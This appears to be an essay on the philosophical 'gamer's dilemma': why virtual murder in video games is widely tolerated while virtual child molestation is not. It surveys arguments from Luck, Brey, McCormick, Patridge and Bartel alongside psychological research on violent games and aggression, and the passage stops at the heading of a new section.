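# The Gamer's Dilemma: Virtual Murder, Virtual Molestation and the Evidence of Moral Intuition

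## Virtual wrongdoing and what was said about it before 2009

In the *Grand Theft Auto* games, a player can steer a car onto the pavement and run over a pedestrian. Most players seem to find nothing wrong with this, since it hurts nobody. Yet many of them would think it wrong to play a game in which the player molests a child, although that would hurt nobody either. The philosopher Morgan Luck (2009) named this problem in *The gamer's dilemma*. To resolve it, players must either find a moral difference between the two acts or give up one of the two judgements.

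In this debate, a *virtual act* is something a player does through a game character to a *computer-controlled character*, which is moved by software rather than by another person. *Virtual murder* is a virtual act that would be murder if the game world were real, such as running down a pedestrian on purpose. *Virtual child molestation*, which Luck's paper called "virtual paedophilia", is a virtual act that would be child molestation under the same condition. Ryland (2019) points out in *Getting away with murder* that many on-screen killings are not virtual murder, because killing in self-defence, in a just war or by accident is not murder outside games either.

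Computer-controlled characters, such as the pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto*, have no person behind them, so the restriction to them excludes a different problem. In an online game, the victim may be a character that another person has spent months playing. Ryland discusses a 2006 case in *World of Warcraft* in which a group of players held an in-game funeral for a member who had died in real life, and a rival group massacred the mourners. She argues that some killings of this sort exploit the people behind the characters, who had no opportunity to consent.

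In philosophers' terms, the pedestrian is not a *moral patient*, a being that one can wrong. Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, gives this as the players' own reason for regarding virtual murder as *permissible*, meaning not wrong, though not necessarily admirable or in good taste. The judgement that virtual molestation is impermissible usually comes without such a reason. It is a *moral intuition*, a judgement that something is right or wrong which seems true to the person making it, though they have not inferred it from an argument. Disgust alone is not a moral intuition, since someone can find a thing disgusting without thinking that anyone does wrong by doing it. Part of the later debate is about whether people who recoil from virtual molestation are making a moral judgement at all.

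Many moral philosophers would decide how much such a judgement should count by using *reflective equilibrium*, a method they take from John Rawls, in which one adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Tillson (2018), in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, applies it to this problem. One begins with the judgements one holds most firmly and has made in good conditions, knowing the facts and without self-interest or distress. One then looks for the simplest principles that explain the most of these judgements and overturn the fewest.

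Suppose a player says that running over the pedestrian is innocent because an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. The same principle makes virtual molestation permissible. A player who cannot believe that has to drop or restrict the principle, or conclude that one of the two judgements was mistaken, and the method does not determine which. Tillson adds that anyone who discards a judgement should ideally be able to explain how it went wrong, since it had recently seemed as sound as the rest. The "wide" form of the method also includes non-moral beliefs. Tillson's example is the dispute over votes for women, which was partly about women's intellectual abilities. Here the corresponding beliefs would include whatever psychologists can establish about how games affect players.

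### Amoralism, moralism and the magic circle

One response to the problem is to deny that morality applies inside games. Montefiore and Formosa (2022), in *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, call this the amoralist view and find it in the familiar protest that "it's only a game". For the amoralist, a player who runs over a pedestrian has only moved pixels. Luck mentions the comparison with taking a pawn in chess. Moralists hold that at least some acts inside a game are open to moral criticism. They need not think that all such acts are wrong, or that any is nearly as bad as its real counterpart.

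Amoralists often appeal to the "magic circle", an idea from the historian Johan Huizinga's *Homo Ludens* (1938). On this account, play happens in a space set apart from ordinary life, where different rules replace the ordinary ones during the game. Ryland gives the example of a rugby tackle, which would be assault if done to a stranger in the street.

The rugby example gives the amoralist only limited support. A tackle is acceptable largely because both players have agreed to a game that includes tackling, and their agreement is an ordinary moral reason that also applies off the pitch. A player who used the scrum as cover for breaking an enemy's fingers could not excuse it by appealing to the magic circle. The example supports the weaker idea that a game changes the facts on which a moral judgement depends. A single-player game changes them drastically, since there is no opponent to injure,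 but it still takes an argument to show that the player therefore does nothing open to criticism.

Attitudes and desires also pass through the circle in both directions, which is why the economist Edward Castronova suggested that "membrane" is a better word, as Soraker and Brey (2014) report. Christopher Bartel, in a guest post for the blog *Aesthetics for Birds*, uses photographs to attack the step from "only images" to "morally neutral". A photograph is also only an image, a piece of glossy paper, yet Bartel thinks that harming one can be a moral matter. One might reply that damaging a widow's only picture of her husband is wrong because of the widow, so the example involves a real victim after all. Still, the example shows that "it's only an image" does not settle the question by itself.

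Amoralism has the merit of consistency, since under it killing a virtual pedestrian and molesting a virtual child have the same moral status. Most people who use it to defend *Grand Theft Auto* do not want that result.

### Brey on acting in virtual reality

The philosopher Philip Brey wrote *The Ethics of Representation and Action in Virtual Reality* (1999) when the controversial games were *Postal*, which rewarded players for killing bystanders, and *Carmageddon*, a racing game that gave points for driving over pedestrians. Brey reports that the pedestrians in *Carmageddon* looked like zombies and had green blood in the censored British version, and were robots in the German one. No version harmed a real person, so the censors must have thought that the figures' appearance mattered.

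Brey's main contribution was to distinguish games from films and novels. A reader or viewer takes in a story, while a player chooses and acts, and so gets some first-person experience of what the act is like. One can therefore ask about the player's choices as well as the game's content. Simon Penny, in *Representation, Enaction, and the Ethics of Simulation*, makes a related point about bodily interaction and worries that some interactive works could train people for behaviour outside them.

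Brey then asked what could be wrong with murdering or robbing a virtual person. He started from Kant's principle that we must treat persons with respect, as ends and never merely as means. A simulated person is not a person, so we owe it nothing directly. Brey found two indirect arguments that such acts could still be wrong.

The first, the argument from moral development, extends Kant's view of cruelty to animals. Kant thought that animals have no moral claim on us of their own, but that a person who is cruel to them becomes hard towards people, since we respond to both with the same feelings. Virtual people resemble real ones more closely than animals do, so cruelty to virtual people might harden us at least as much. Brey recognised that this is a psychological claim and called it inconclusive without evidence.

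Brey's other argument concerns psychological harm to third parties. People identify with representations of themselves or of groups they belong to, and may feel abused when others treat those representations with contempt. His example is a nonviolent game, *Virtual Surgeon: Open Heart*, which let players perform a detailed operation for fun. Heart patients and their relatives in the Netherlands objected to it. One could reply that people should learn not to identify with figures in a game. Brey thought that the right to act had to be weighed against the right not to be offended, with each side hearing the other's reasons, and that no philosopher could do this weighing in advance.

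Both arguments also have a consequentialist form, based on the balance of good and bad results. The question is then whether virtual cruelty leads to real harm, or whether the distress of the people it offends outweighs the players' enjoyment.

Neither argument yet distinguishes virtual molestation from virtual murder. Cruelty might harden players in either case. The argument from offence looks more promising, because people would probably be more distressed by a game about molestation than by one about murder. But much of their distress presumably comes from already thinking the act is wrong, so it cannot fully explain why the act is wrong.

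Some of the evidence Brey asked for now exists. Tillson cites a 2017 review for the American Psychological Association, which found that violent games had consistent adverse effects on players' social behaviour and thinking, but found too few studies of actual violence to say much about it. Montefiore and Formosa add that the effect on aggression is not large, and that researchers have, understandably, done little work on the effects of virtual molestation. So nobody can now say that one act does more damage than the other, as the argument would require.

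Brey thought it too early to decide whether virtual wrongdoing is wrong. He put the firmer duties on designers, who decide which acts a game allows, how it shows their consequences and whether it rewards them. He argued that designers should think about these choices, but he also warned against paternalism, because a player who cannot behave badly is not acting freely when behaving well.

### McCormick's three tests

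In *Is It Wrong to Play Violent Video Games?* (2001), Matt McCormick examined which of three traditions of moral theory could explain the unease about such games.

Utilitarians judge an act by the happiness and suffering it causes. Violent play might make a person less able to feel for others and so more likely to harm someone. McCormick called acts with this sort of effect "risk-increasing". But a utilitarian has to weigh the added risk against the pleasure of all the players who never harm anyone, and McCormick did not find a substantial utilitarian objection to violent play.

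The Kantian did little better. On Ryland's account of the paper, McCormick allowed that a player who gloats over a beaten human opponent fails to respect that person. But people can be bad sports at dominoes or boxing too, and he thought good sportsmanship was recommended rather than strictly required. The Kantian could still appeal to the indirect duty not to harden oneself. But McCormick observed that Kant accepted the work of butchers and surgeons, which may make them indifferent to pain, because it benefits society. The enjoyment games give could excuse them in the same way.

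David Waddington objected in 2007, as Ryland reports, that society needs butchers and surgeons but does not need violent games. The objection is fair, because enjoyment is a weaker excuse than necessity. But players need an excuse only if violent games harden them, which is Brey's unanswered question.

McCormick thought the Aristotelian account was the best. It holds that a person flourishes by having a good character, which develops through what they repeatedly do. On this view, taking part in convincing simulations of immoral acts gradually erodes the player's character and so harms the player, even if no one else suffers. To illustrate this, McCormick imagined a device like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, a room that can simulate any scene, and wrote of the "holo-murderers" and "holo-paedophiles" who might use it.

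This may be a prediction that virtual vice will become a habit, in which case it depends, like the other arguments, on evidence about later behaviour. Or it may be a claim that the fault lies in the player's state of mind at the time. John Danaher's "The ethics of virtual rape" (2014), a post on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, develops the second reading. It argues that although the events in the game are fictional, the player's enjoyment of them is real, so an Aristotelian can criticise that enjoyment without predicting how the player will later behave. But if enjoying a simulated wrong is a character flaw, the millions of people who play *Grand Theft Auto* and kill its pedestrians seem to have it, unless they enjoy something other than the killing.

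The defence of violent games came close to the same difficulty. In *Towards an Ethics of Video Gaming*, Tavinor (2007) argued that critics cannot count the murders in a game among its bad consequences, because no murders take place. Pretending to be violent is no more violence than pretending to telephone is telephoning. Tavinor also drew on psychological work suggesting that the mind quarantines make-believe, so that practising a violent routine in a game need not carry over into real life. He conceded that games cause real fear, anger and elation, and that what people imagine is not morally neutral, asking his readers to consider how they respond to someone who fantasises about cannibalism or paedophilia. But his consequentialist approach counts the enjoyment of such content as a benefit, and he left the wider question open. Neil Levy had already written about virtual child pornography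 in 2002.

### What games contain and what the rules forbid

Some of these cases come from real games. *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) includes a level in which the player can take part in a mass shooting at an airport. In *RapeLay* (2006) the player enacts rape, and Garry Young, in IAI's *The Gamer's Dilemma*, wrote that games of this kind were not available in Britain or the United States. Young calls this pattern selective prohibition. In a comment under the same article, he cites a British act of 2009 that made it a crime to possess virtual images judged paedophilic, and an American act of 2003 that allows virtual depictions of child abuse only if they are not obscene. On 11 July 2025, according to the news site 404 Media, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout called on payment companies to stop serving platforms that host games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse.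 Four days later Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, changed its guidelines, and GosuGamers' *Valve updates Steam policy with vague adult content restrictions* counted about 22 adult games removed soon afterwards. The new clause bars content that may break the rules of payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers, and gives no examples. Valve, which owns Steam, cited the payment companies' rules in a statement quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Valve gets pressured by payment processors with a new rule* (2025), so it did not have to say what was wrong with the games it withdrew. In 2026 Valve rated a vampire role-playing game "Adults Only" and took it off sale in some countries, as reported in PC Gamer's *Upcoming vampire RPG Nighthawks has been removed from Steam search*. Valve seems to have relented since, if this is the same game as the one in GamesRadar+'s *Valve finally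 backs down after age-restricting a Steam vampire RPG*, which reports that the game contains no sex or nudity.

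## Luck's dilemma of 2009 and the five answers he rejected

Luck's paper turned the usual defence of violent games against the people who rely on it. One can state the problem as three claims, each of which seems plausible, although they cannot all be true:

1. Virtual murder is permissible.
2. Virtual child molestation is impermissible.
3. No morally relevant difference separates the two acts.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims must reject the third. For example, a player who thinks virtual murder is fine and finds no relevant difference between it and virtual molestation must conclude that virtual molestation is fine too.

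Luck defined the two acts so that nobody could escape the problem through a borderline case. The player is a mentally competent adult whose character is also an adult. The victim of virtual murder represents an adult and does not come back to life. Many games revive characters after a few seconds, and a killing that is soon undone is not much like murder.

In *Introducing the Gamer's Dilemma*, Young (2016) quotes the defence that Luck attributed to players: "no one is actually harmed as a result of a virtual harm". Virtual molestation, like virtual murder, has no real victim, so the defence justifies both or neither.

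Each way out of the dilemma has a drawback. Someone who gives up the first claim has to condemn a large part of the games industry. Young cites a sample of 1,117 games, of which 445 were violent and 113 intensely so, and reports that *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* sold 4.7 million copies in Britain and the United States on its first day. Not all of this violence is murder, but much of it is. Tillson accepts this consequence in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* and argues that virtual murder is wrong. Someone who gives up the second claim has to say that a player who molests a virtual child does nothing wrong, which most people find repugnant. Giving up the third claim is the most attractive option, but it requires a difference between the acts. Young mentions that a player could also admit to holding two views that they cannot defend together. This causes little trouble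 unless somebody proposes to ban the games the player likes, because the player would then need a reason to oppose the ban.

Luck examined five differences that might justify treating virtual murder and virtual molestation differently, and found that none of them did. His argument by elimination cannot rule out a difference that nobody has thought of yet. He did not argue that virtual molestation is permissible.

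### Social acceptance

The simplest answer is that society accepts games about murder but not games about molestation. Luck replied that this may explain why people judge the two acts differently, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

In *Resolving the Gamer's Dilemma* (2016), Young supports this reply with the example of Japan, which banned the production and distribution of sexual images of real children in 1999 and their possession in 2014, but left drawn images legal. If convention decided the matter, the same virtual act could be wrong in London but not in Tokyo.

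The example is weaker than it looks, because a government can leave something legal without approving of it. Young reports that the Japanese government was worried about freedom of expression. Young also gives a better example: majorities have wrongly condemned homosexuality and interracial couples.

A defender of convention could say that wide agreement is still some evidence of a moral difference. But that difference would be something other than the agreement itself, and the defender would still have to identify it.

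### Pleasure in the idea of the act

Another possible answer is that anyone who enjoys virtual molestation must take pleasure in the idea of real molestation, while a player can enjoy virtual murder without liking the idea of murder. A chess player who takes a pawn enjoys getting closer to winning, and someone who shoots a guard in a video game may enjoy the same thing. Luck connected this answer with McCormick's view that simulated vice erodes the player's character.

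Luck replied by imagining a game in which the player tries to steal the Crown Jewels and one way to succeed involves virtual molestation. A player might choose that route only to win, so competition can motivate virtual molestation too. John Danaher points out in a summary of Luck's paper that virtual murder can also lack this motive, since players of *Grand Theft Auto* often run over pedestrians when they gain nothing by it.

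The Crown Jewels example shows that the player need not enjoy the idea of molestation, but it doesn't show that players usually wouldn't. In *Motivation, Discrimination and Special Status*, Young (2016) discusses a legal argument of this kind. Goldblatt argued in 2012 that virtual child pornography attracts a narrow audience that it is likely to arouse, while violent entertainment attracts a general audience. Young replies that someone who enjoys an idea has not necessarily acted on it and may never do so. Young adds that there is too little research on players' motives to draw any conclusion about them.

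Even without research, it seems likely that a game built around molestation would mostly attract people who liked the idea. But what most of the audience likes gives no reason to object to the player who only wants the jewels, and most people would probably object to that player too. If so, they object to something besides the pleasure.

It is also unclear what harm the pleasure does. Young asks what further harm playing the game does to a person who already likes the idea of molestation. McCormick would answer that repeating a simulated vice makes it a habit. But repetition should have this effect whatever the player's motive, and players repeat virtual murder constantly.

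Players may also enjoy virtual murder because it is wrong. Young cites the philosopher Thomas Nys for the view that part of the thrill of a violent game is breaking a moral rule that the player accepts outside it. Someone who enjoys virtual murder in this way does not want to kill anyone. The claim that nobody could enjoy virtual molestation in the same way needs an argument, because the feeling that nobody could is one of the intuitions in dispute.

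### Singling out children

Luck noticed that people who accept random virtual murder would probably not accept a game about murdering only Jews or only homosexuals. Unfairly singling out a group for harm seems to be a further harm. Virtual molestation may therefore be worse than virtual murder, because child molestation always singles out children, while murder need not single out any group.

Luck replied that if murder is much more harmful than molestation, the further harm of singling out a group may not make up the difference. He observed that parents want to protect their children from harm, and that it is not clear they would rather have a child murdered than molested.

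Young sets this out with letters. Let A be the harm of a murder, B the harm of a sexual assault and C the further harm of singling out a group. Suppose that murder is worse than sexual assault, so that A > B. The answer needs molestation to be worse than random murder, which means that B + C > A. But a murder can also single out children, and its harm is then A + C, which is greater than B + C. The full ordering is:

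A + C > B + C > A

Young finds this incoherent because it implies that parents should prefer their child to be molested rather than murdered if the killer targets children, but murdered rather than molested if the killer picks victims at random.

That is certainly a strange thing to tell parents, but the strangeness may come from asking them about one child. If singling out a group wrongs the whole group, then C falls on others besides the victim, and parents thinking about their own child have reason to leave most of it out. Young's other complaint, that nobody knows how to measure A, B or C, is stronger, because without some idea of their sizes we cannot tell whether B + C is greater than A.

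The answer also separates the wrong cases. Young imagines two murder games that differ only in their victims, who are random citizens in one and members of a chosen minority in the other. Most people would find the second game worse, so singling out a group does seem to matter, but here it distinguishes two kinds of virtual murder, not murder from molestation. Danaher points out the opposite problem, that a game of indiscriminate sexual assault would pass the test because it singles out nobody, yet hardly anyone who objects to virtual molestation would accept it.

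### The special status of childhood

Luck then considered whether children have a special moral status. They are innocent and defenceless, which seems to make harming a child worse than harming an adult.

Luck accepted that children have a special status, but thought this only supports comparisons in which the victim's age is the sole difference. It can explain why murdering a child is worse than murdering an adult, and why molesting a child is worse than sexually assaulting an adult. But the dilemma compares child molestation with adult murder, so both the victim's age and the act differ. One can believe that children have a special status and still think that murdering an adult is worse than molesting a child.

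Young lists several games that let the player kill children: the first two *Fallout* games, *Deus Ex* and its sequel *Invisible War*, *Dying Light* and *No More Room in Hell*. Britain and the United States permit these games. But if the victim's status as a child explained why virtual molestation is impermissible, virtual child murder should be impermissible too.

This evidence has some limits. The children in *No More Room in Hell* are zombies, and a game's sale shows that the law tolerates it, not that players think everything in it is innocent. Many designers leave children out of their games or make them impossible to kill, which suggests that virtual child murder does make people uneasy. Still, if people object to virtual child molestation much more than to virtual child murder, the victim is a child in both cases, so the victim's status cannot explain the difference and a better answer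 would have to involve the act.

Danaher has a more general doubt about this answer and the one about singling out a group. Both apply something true of real children to a virtual child, but a game character is neither innocent nor defenceless, since nobody is there to be either. Both answers therefore need a principle that connects how bad a virtual act is with how bad the real act would be. That principle would also count against virtual murder, because real murder is about as bad as anything a person can do.

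### The likelihood of real harm

The remaining answer depends on facts about players. It holds that an act is immoral if it is significantly likely to result in harm, and that virtual molestation is likely to lead to real molestation but virtual murder is not likely to lead to real murder.

Luck thought the evidence that virtual molestation leads to the real crime was weak, and there was also some evidence linking violent games to harm. He also argued that if virtual molestation made the real crime less likely, for instance by giving people an outlet for their desires, someone who relied only on the likelihood of harm would seem to have no objection to it.

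Young also finds a gap in the logic. If being likely to cause harm is *sufficient* to make an act wrong, then virtual molestation is wrong if it is likely to cause harm. But virtual murder could still be wrong for some other reason, even if it is unlikely to cause harm. Concluding that it is permissible requires the further claim that an act is wrong *only if* it is likely to cause harm.

Many people don't believe that. Young describes a study in which participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in private, with no bad consequences. Participants typically called it immoral, although many found it hard to believe that no harm had resulted. They may have been judging the harm such acts usually do, so the study doesn't clearly show that people consider harmless acts immoral.

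The gap may not matter much to an ordinary player. Someone who already thinks virtual murder is permissible, and knows of no objection to it except possible harm, only needs to show that the harm is unlikely. The more serious question is whether the answer's factual assumptions are true.

### What research on violent games has found

Most of the research is about *aggression*, which can be as minor as shouting at someone or pushing them. Researchers often measure its connection with violent games as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They combine results mainly through *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies.

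In a large meta-analysis, Craig Anderson and colleagues (2010) found an average correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who has long criticised this research, found a correlation of about 0.06 in a 2015 meta-analysis. Suppose people were split into two equal groups by how much they play violent games. If there were no relationship, 50 out of 100 people in the group that plays more would be more aggressive than the median person. With a correlation of 0.19 the number would be about 56, and with 0.06 about 52, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve.

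A correlation could arise because aggressive people choose violent games. Studies that measure the same people more than once can partly address this. Jay Hull and two colleagues combined 24 such studies in 2018 and found an effect on later physical aggression of about 0.11, or about 0.08 after controlling for other factors. Ferguson told Scientific American that the researchers "don't find much" and were trying to make it sound like more.

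Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, argued that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They looked at how the effects were distributed, not only at the averages. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, most of the effects were above zero, but not by much. The two researchers took this as considerable agreement that violent games have small harmful effects on aggressive behaviour. They also noted that the field has no agreed threshold for an effect that matters in the real world. Where to set that threshold is partly a moral question, so more data may not settle it.

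The American Psychological Association holds a similar position. Its 2015 task force, like the 2017 review Tillson cites, linked violent games to aggression but not to criminal violence, as Neuroscience News' *Insufficient Evidence to Link Violent Video Games to Violent Crimes* reported. In 2020 the association warned against blaming violence on games. Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say* quotes it as affirming only a "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024) calls the 2020 statement reasonable when read carefully, but says such announcements may confuse the public.

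Critics think even this is too strong. Ferguson and his colleagues had trouble reproducing the task force's meta-analysis, because it included some studies without relevant data and left out many others. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, Ferguson says the evidence did not support the 2015 conclusions. His team found a negligible relationship with aggressive behaviour and a stronger one with desensitisation, though they suspected that weak methods had inflated the results. Desensitisation is the outcome closest to Brey's worry that virtual cruelty hardens people. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, add that poor research practices affected many of the studies in earlier meta-analyses. Their own study found no measurable effect of playing time on aggressive feelings.

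The most recent disputes are about how to analyse the same data. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein reported no link between violent games and aggression. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed their data with different measures and statistical controls and found one. Lacko and colleagues also reported no significant effect in 2024. Teng and Bushman reanalysed that data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). They found that people who played more violent games were more aggressive than other people, but within the same person, more exposure to these games went with less aggression. This is roughly what one would expect if aggressive people like violent games and the games do not make them more aggressive, although Teng and Bushman warn against inferring causes from correlational data. In a reply, *Analytical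 Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko's team defends its measures. The team concedes that scoring people by the most violent game they reported was imperfect, but it had not asked how long people spent on each game.

Experiments avoid the problem that players choose their own games, and several have used *Grand Theft Auto*. *What two decades of psychology research say about Grand Theft Auto* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which 194 students played for 15 minutes, either killing bystanders or going bowling in the game. Those who killed reported more anger afterwards. In Singapore, students who played for 12 hours over three weeks did not differ from a control group in overall aggression or empathy, although their attitudes became slightly more favourable to violence. They were also less likely than the control group to think that stealing a car is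 easy or common, even though it takes seconds in the game. Simone Kühn's team in Germany ran a two-month trial, which 77 adults completed, and found no lasting increase in aggression.

Murder is too rare for any of these experiments to measure, so researchers have to use crime statistics. Petrova (2026), in *Violent video games do not drive real-world crime, national data shows*, describes a 2015 study that compared game sales with American crime figures and found no increase in violence when people played more, and a decrease in some periods. Kovac, in *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, reports that the American violent crime rate fell by 49 percent between 1993 and 2022, while games became much more popular. Brad Bushman, who co-wrote the 2026 reanalysis, told Kovac that crime would have fallen even further without violent games. National figures cannot rule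 this out, because many other things changed over the same years, but they make a large effect hard to believe.

The part of the harm answer about virtual murder is therefore fairly well supported. Violent games may make players slightly more aggressive, but there is no good evidence that they make players kill.

### How little is known about virtual sexual violence

There is almost no direct evidence on virtual molestation, and the laws against virtual child pornography make the relevant games especially hard to study. *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality*, a review of research on harassment and assault in virtual reality, only briefly discusses games such as *Custer's Revenge* (1982) and *Rape Day*, which its developer cancelled in 2019 before its public release. The review refers readers elsewhere for more on these games.

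Young therefore has to rely on research on other subjects. In a 2008 experiment, Bryant and Linz showed adults pornography in which adult performers appeared to be around the age of consent. Afterwards, viewers more readily associated sex with ordinary pictures of minors, but they did not become more accepting of child pornography or child abuse. The experiment measured associations and attitudes, not behaviour, and its participants only watched and did not act as a player does.

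Other studies follow people convicted of possessing images of real abuse. Seto and Eke found in 2005 that offenders with no history of hands-on abuse did not go on to commit it during the follow-up period. Young also cites researchers who think an interest in such images makes hands-on abuse more likely. Convicted offenders may differ from people who would play a game, and the studies count only offences that were discovered. They also provide little evidence about whether the images caused any later abuse, since a sexual interest in children could cause both.

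Some weak evidence supports Luck's suggestion about an outlet. Diamond and Uchiyama (1999) found that recorded sex crimes in Japan fell as pornography, including comics, became more available. Like the American figures on game sales, this is a national trend, so it does not show what any individual would have done otherwise.

### What evidence would make the harm answer succeed

The harm answer depends on a comparison between the two virtual acts. Showing that virtual molestation carries some risk would not be enough, because virtual murder may carry some too. Montefiore and Formosa imagine a case in which virtual murder leads to minor aggression, such as pushing, while virtual molestation leads to the abuse of children. The second harm is so much worse that the difference would clearly be morally relevant. They stress that this is speculation and regard the harm answer as a live option that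 has to wait for evidence. They also point out that a lack of evidence for a harm does not show that the harm is absent.

We can compare the two roughly by multiplying the increase in the probability of a real crime by the harm the crime does, which gives the *expected harm* of playing. The answer succeeds if the expected harm of virtual molestation is high enough to make it wrong and the expected harm of virtual murder is not.

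It also matters whether one counts the harm per player or in total. Suppose 4.7 million people buy a murder game that raises each buyer's chance of killing someone by one in a million. That would lead to about five extra killings. Now suppose 10,000 people play a molestation game that raises each player's chance of abusing a child by one in 10,000. That would lead to about one extra case of abuse. In this invented example, the molestation game is a hundred times riskier per player, but the murder game does more damage overall. Someone who wants to condemn the individual player's act should probably look at the risk per player. A government deciding which games to ban might care more about the total.

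The evidence would also have to show that the game causes the abuse. Randomly assigning people to play is the best way to find out what a game causes, but no ethics committee would approve such an experiment with virtual molestation. Researchers could instead check whether abuse rose or fell after places changed their laws. But a change in the law may also change how often people report abuse, which would make the results hard to interpret. Researchers would also need to count any abuse the games prevented, as well as any they caused.

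A game can also cause harm without making its player more dangerous. Montefiore and Formosa note that abusers have used child pornography to make abuse seem normal to their victims, and suggest that virtual molestation could raise a similar concern. If abusers could easily use a game this way, that would be a reason against making it, even if most players never harmed anyone. It would be a weaker reason to condemn someone who played it alone.

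Finally, the harm might occur with only some games. The answer would then cover just those games, and people might still object to the rest. Later writers have narrowed the dilemma to particular cases partly for this reason.

If evidence did emerge that virtual molestation leads to real abuse, it would justify the judgement that virtual molestation is wrong. But it would not show that people made that judgement because of the harm, since they made it before they had the evidence. Luck's question about the outlet is a good way to test this. If research showed that virtual molestation prevented abuse, some people would support making it available under supervision, and many of them would probably still think there was something wrong with enjoying it. Those people must be objecting to something other than the risk to real children.

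## Pornography and demeaning imagery, from 2011

Anyone who would object to virtual molestation even after learning that it prevented abuse needs a reason that does not depend on what players do afterwards. Soon after Luck wrote, Stephanie Patridge and Christopher Bartel looked for one in games' imagery.

### Images whose meaning is hard to change

*The Incorrigible Social Meaning of Video Game Imagery* (Patridge, 2010; in print 2011) asks why it seems fine to enjoy some representations of wrongdoing and not others. Patridge's main example is *Custer's Revenge*, which rewards the player with the rape of a captive Native American woman. Suppose a friend enjoys this game and, when you object, replies that it's only a game and you know he isn't racist or sexist. He may be right about himself. Plenty of games about serious crimes bother nobody, so he can reasonably ask why this one is different.

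The philosopher Berys Gaut would say, as an Aristotelian might, that we can criticise a player's enjoyment of a virtual act much as we would criticise enjoyment of the real act. Patridge thinks this condemns too much, because we can infer no more about a person's attitude to organised crime from their enjoyment of *Mafia Wars* than we can about their attitude to farming from their enjoyment of *FarmVille*.

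Patridge's own answer starts from a cartoon of Barack Obama eating watermelon. In the United States, such a drawing is a racial insult, because racist Americans have long used pictures like it to demean black people. An artist who meant it as a compliment would still have drawn an insult, and would at best have been negligent. Patridge says that an image like this has an *incorrigible social meaning*. The meaning is incorrigible because it is very hard to overturn, though an artist might manage it by using the stereotype to attack racism. It is social because facts about a particular society explain why it is so hard to overturn. In a country without that history, the same drawing might mean nothing, or even be flattering. Patridge denies that this makes morality relative. She thinks no one anywhere should enjoy images that support racial oppression, but which images do so varies from place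 to place.

The drawing would still be an insult if it showed a fictional black character, because it demeans a group and not just one man. Patridge thinks *Custer's Revenge* demeans women and Native Americans in the same way. She grants for the sake of argument that the friend knows the history and has no racist or sexist attitudes. She faults him for being insensitive to what the images mean and for lacking sympathy with the people they demean. She counts this as a vice whether or not it causes harm.

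Most shooting games escape this criticism, because the player shoots aliens, spies or a rival faction, and no history of oppression determines what the scene means. Patridge is less sure about *Resident Evil 5*, in which a white hero shoots crowds of African zombies. Its defenders can say that the game is set in Africa and the hero is there to save Africans from the terrorists who spread the infection. She thinks this is not enough to cancel the scenes' association with colonial history.

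So the account can explain why some virtual killings seem worse than others, but it is less able to distinguish murder from molestation. Its examples involve groups that a society has oppressed, and Patridge does not think that society oppresses children as a class in this way. For virtual molestation she relies on a different claim, that anyone who enjoys the thought of sex with young children has a flaw of character, whatever the history of their society. That claim is easy to accept, but it does not depend on social meaning, and it does not apply to a player who does not enjoy the thought.

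### Bartel's argument from child pornography

Bartel proposed a simpler answer in 2012. A game cannot contain a real murder, but it can contain real pornography, just as it can contain real music. His argument has five steps:

1. Virtual molestation depicts sexual acts involving children.
2. Such a depiction is child pornography, even if the child is computer-generated.
3. Child pornography is wrong even when no real child took part, because it makes inequality erotic.
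4. Virtual murder need not be pornography, so it is not wrong for this reason.
5. There is therefore a morally relevant difference between virtual molestation and virtual murder.

In *Virtual Paedophilia as Child Pornography, and Harm Done to Women*, Young (2016) reports that Bartel did not think this was a full solution, since he had left several wider issues aside.

The third step needs the most explanation. Most people would say that child pornography is wrong because it harms the children in it, but a computer-generated child is not a real person. Bartel took his alternative explanation from Levy's *Virtual child pornography* (2002), a response to a United States Supreme Court decision. The court had ruled that virtual child pornography was protected speech, partly because it does not harm actual children. Levy found the evidence that it might harm actual children inconclusive at best,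 but he thought that it harmed other people.

Feminist critics had argued that much pornography presents women's inferiority as sexually exciting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets*, Anne Eaton argues that such pornography trains people to be aroused by women's subordination, and so shapes their attitudes more effectively than other material does. Eaton limits the charge to pornography that makes inequality erotic, since some does not. Levy argued that pornography could show two adults as sexual equals, but that child pornography, virtual or real, always makes inequality erotic, because children are too physically and mentally immature to be adults' sexual equals. In a sexist society this helps to keep women subordinate, so Levy suggested that the objection to virtual child pornography may be "harm to actual women, and not children".

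Bartel called this reasoning surprising. Patridge (2013), in *Pornography, Ethics, and Video Games*, found it less surprising, because people often oppress women by treating them as less than fully adult. She also cited an American study in which 89 percent of the children sexually assaulted in 1999 were girls.

The argument still has a gap, because someone who sees an adult's power over a child presented as exciting might connect it only with age and draw no conclusion about women. Eaton's account concerns pictures that show women as inferior, so the argument needs evidence that pictures of children have the same effect.

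The size of the harm is also a problem. Patridge thinks that ordinary advertising that sexualises women probably does more damage than pornography, because it is everywhere and people accept it. If so, an underwear advertisement on a thousand billboards probably harms women more than one person playing a molestation game at home, yet hardly anyone would think the advertisement worse. Harm to women therefore cannot be people's main objection to the game.

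### Whether it is child pornography at all

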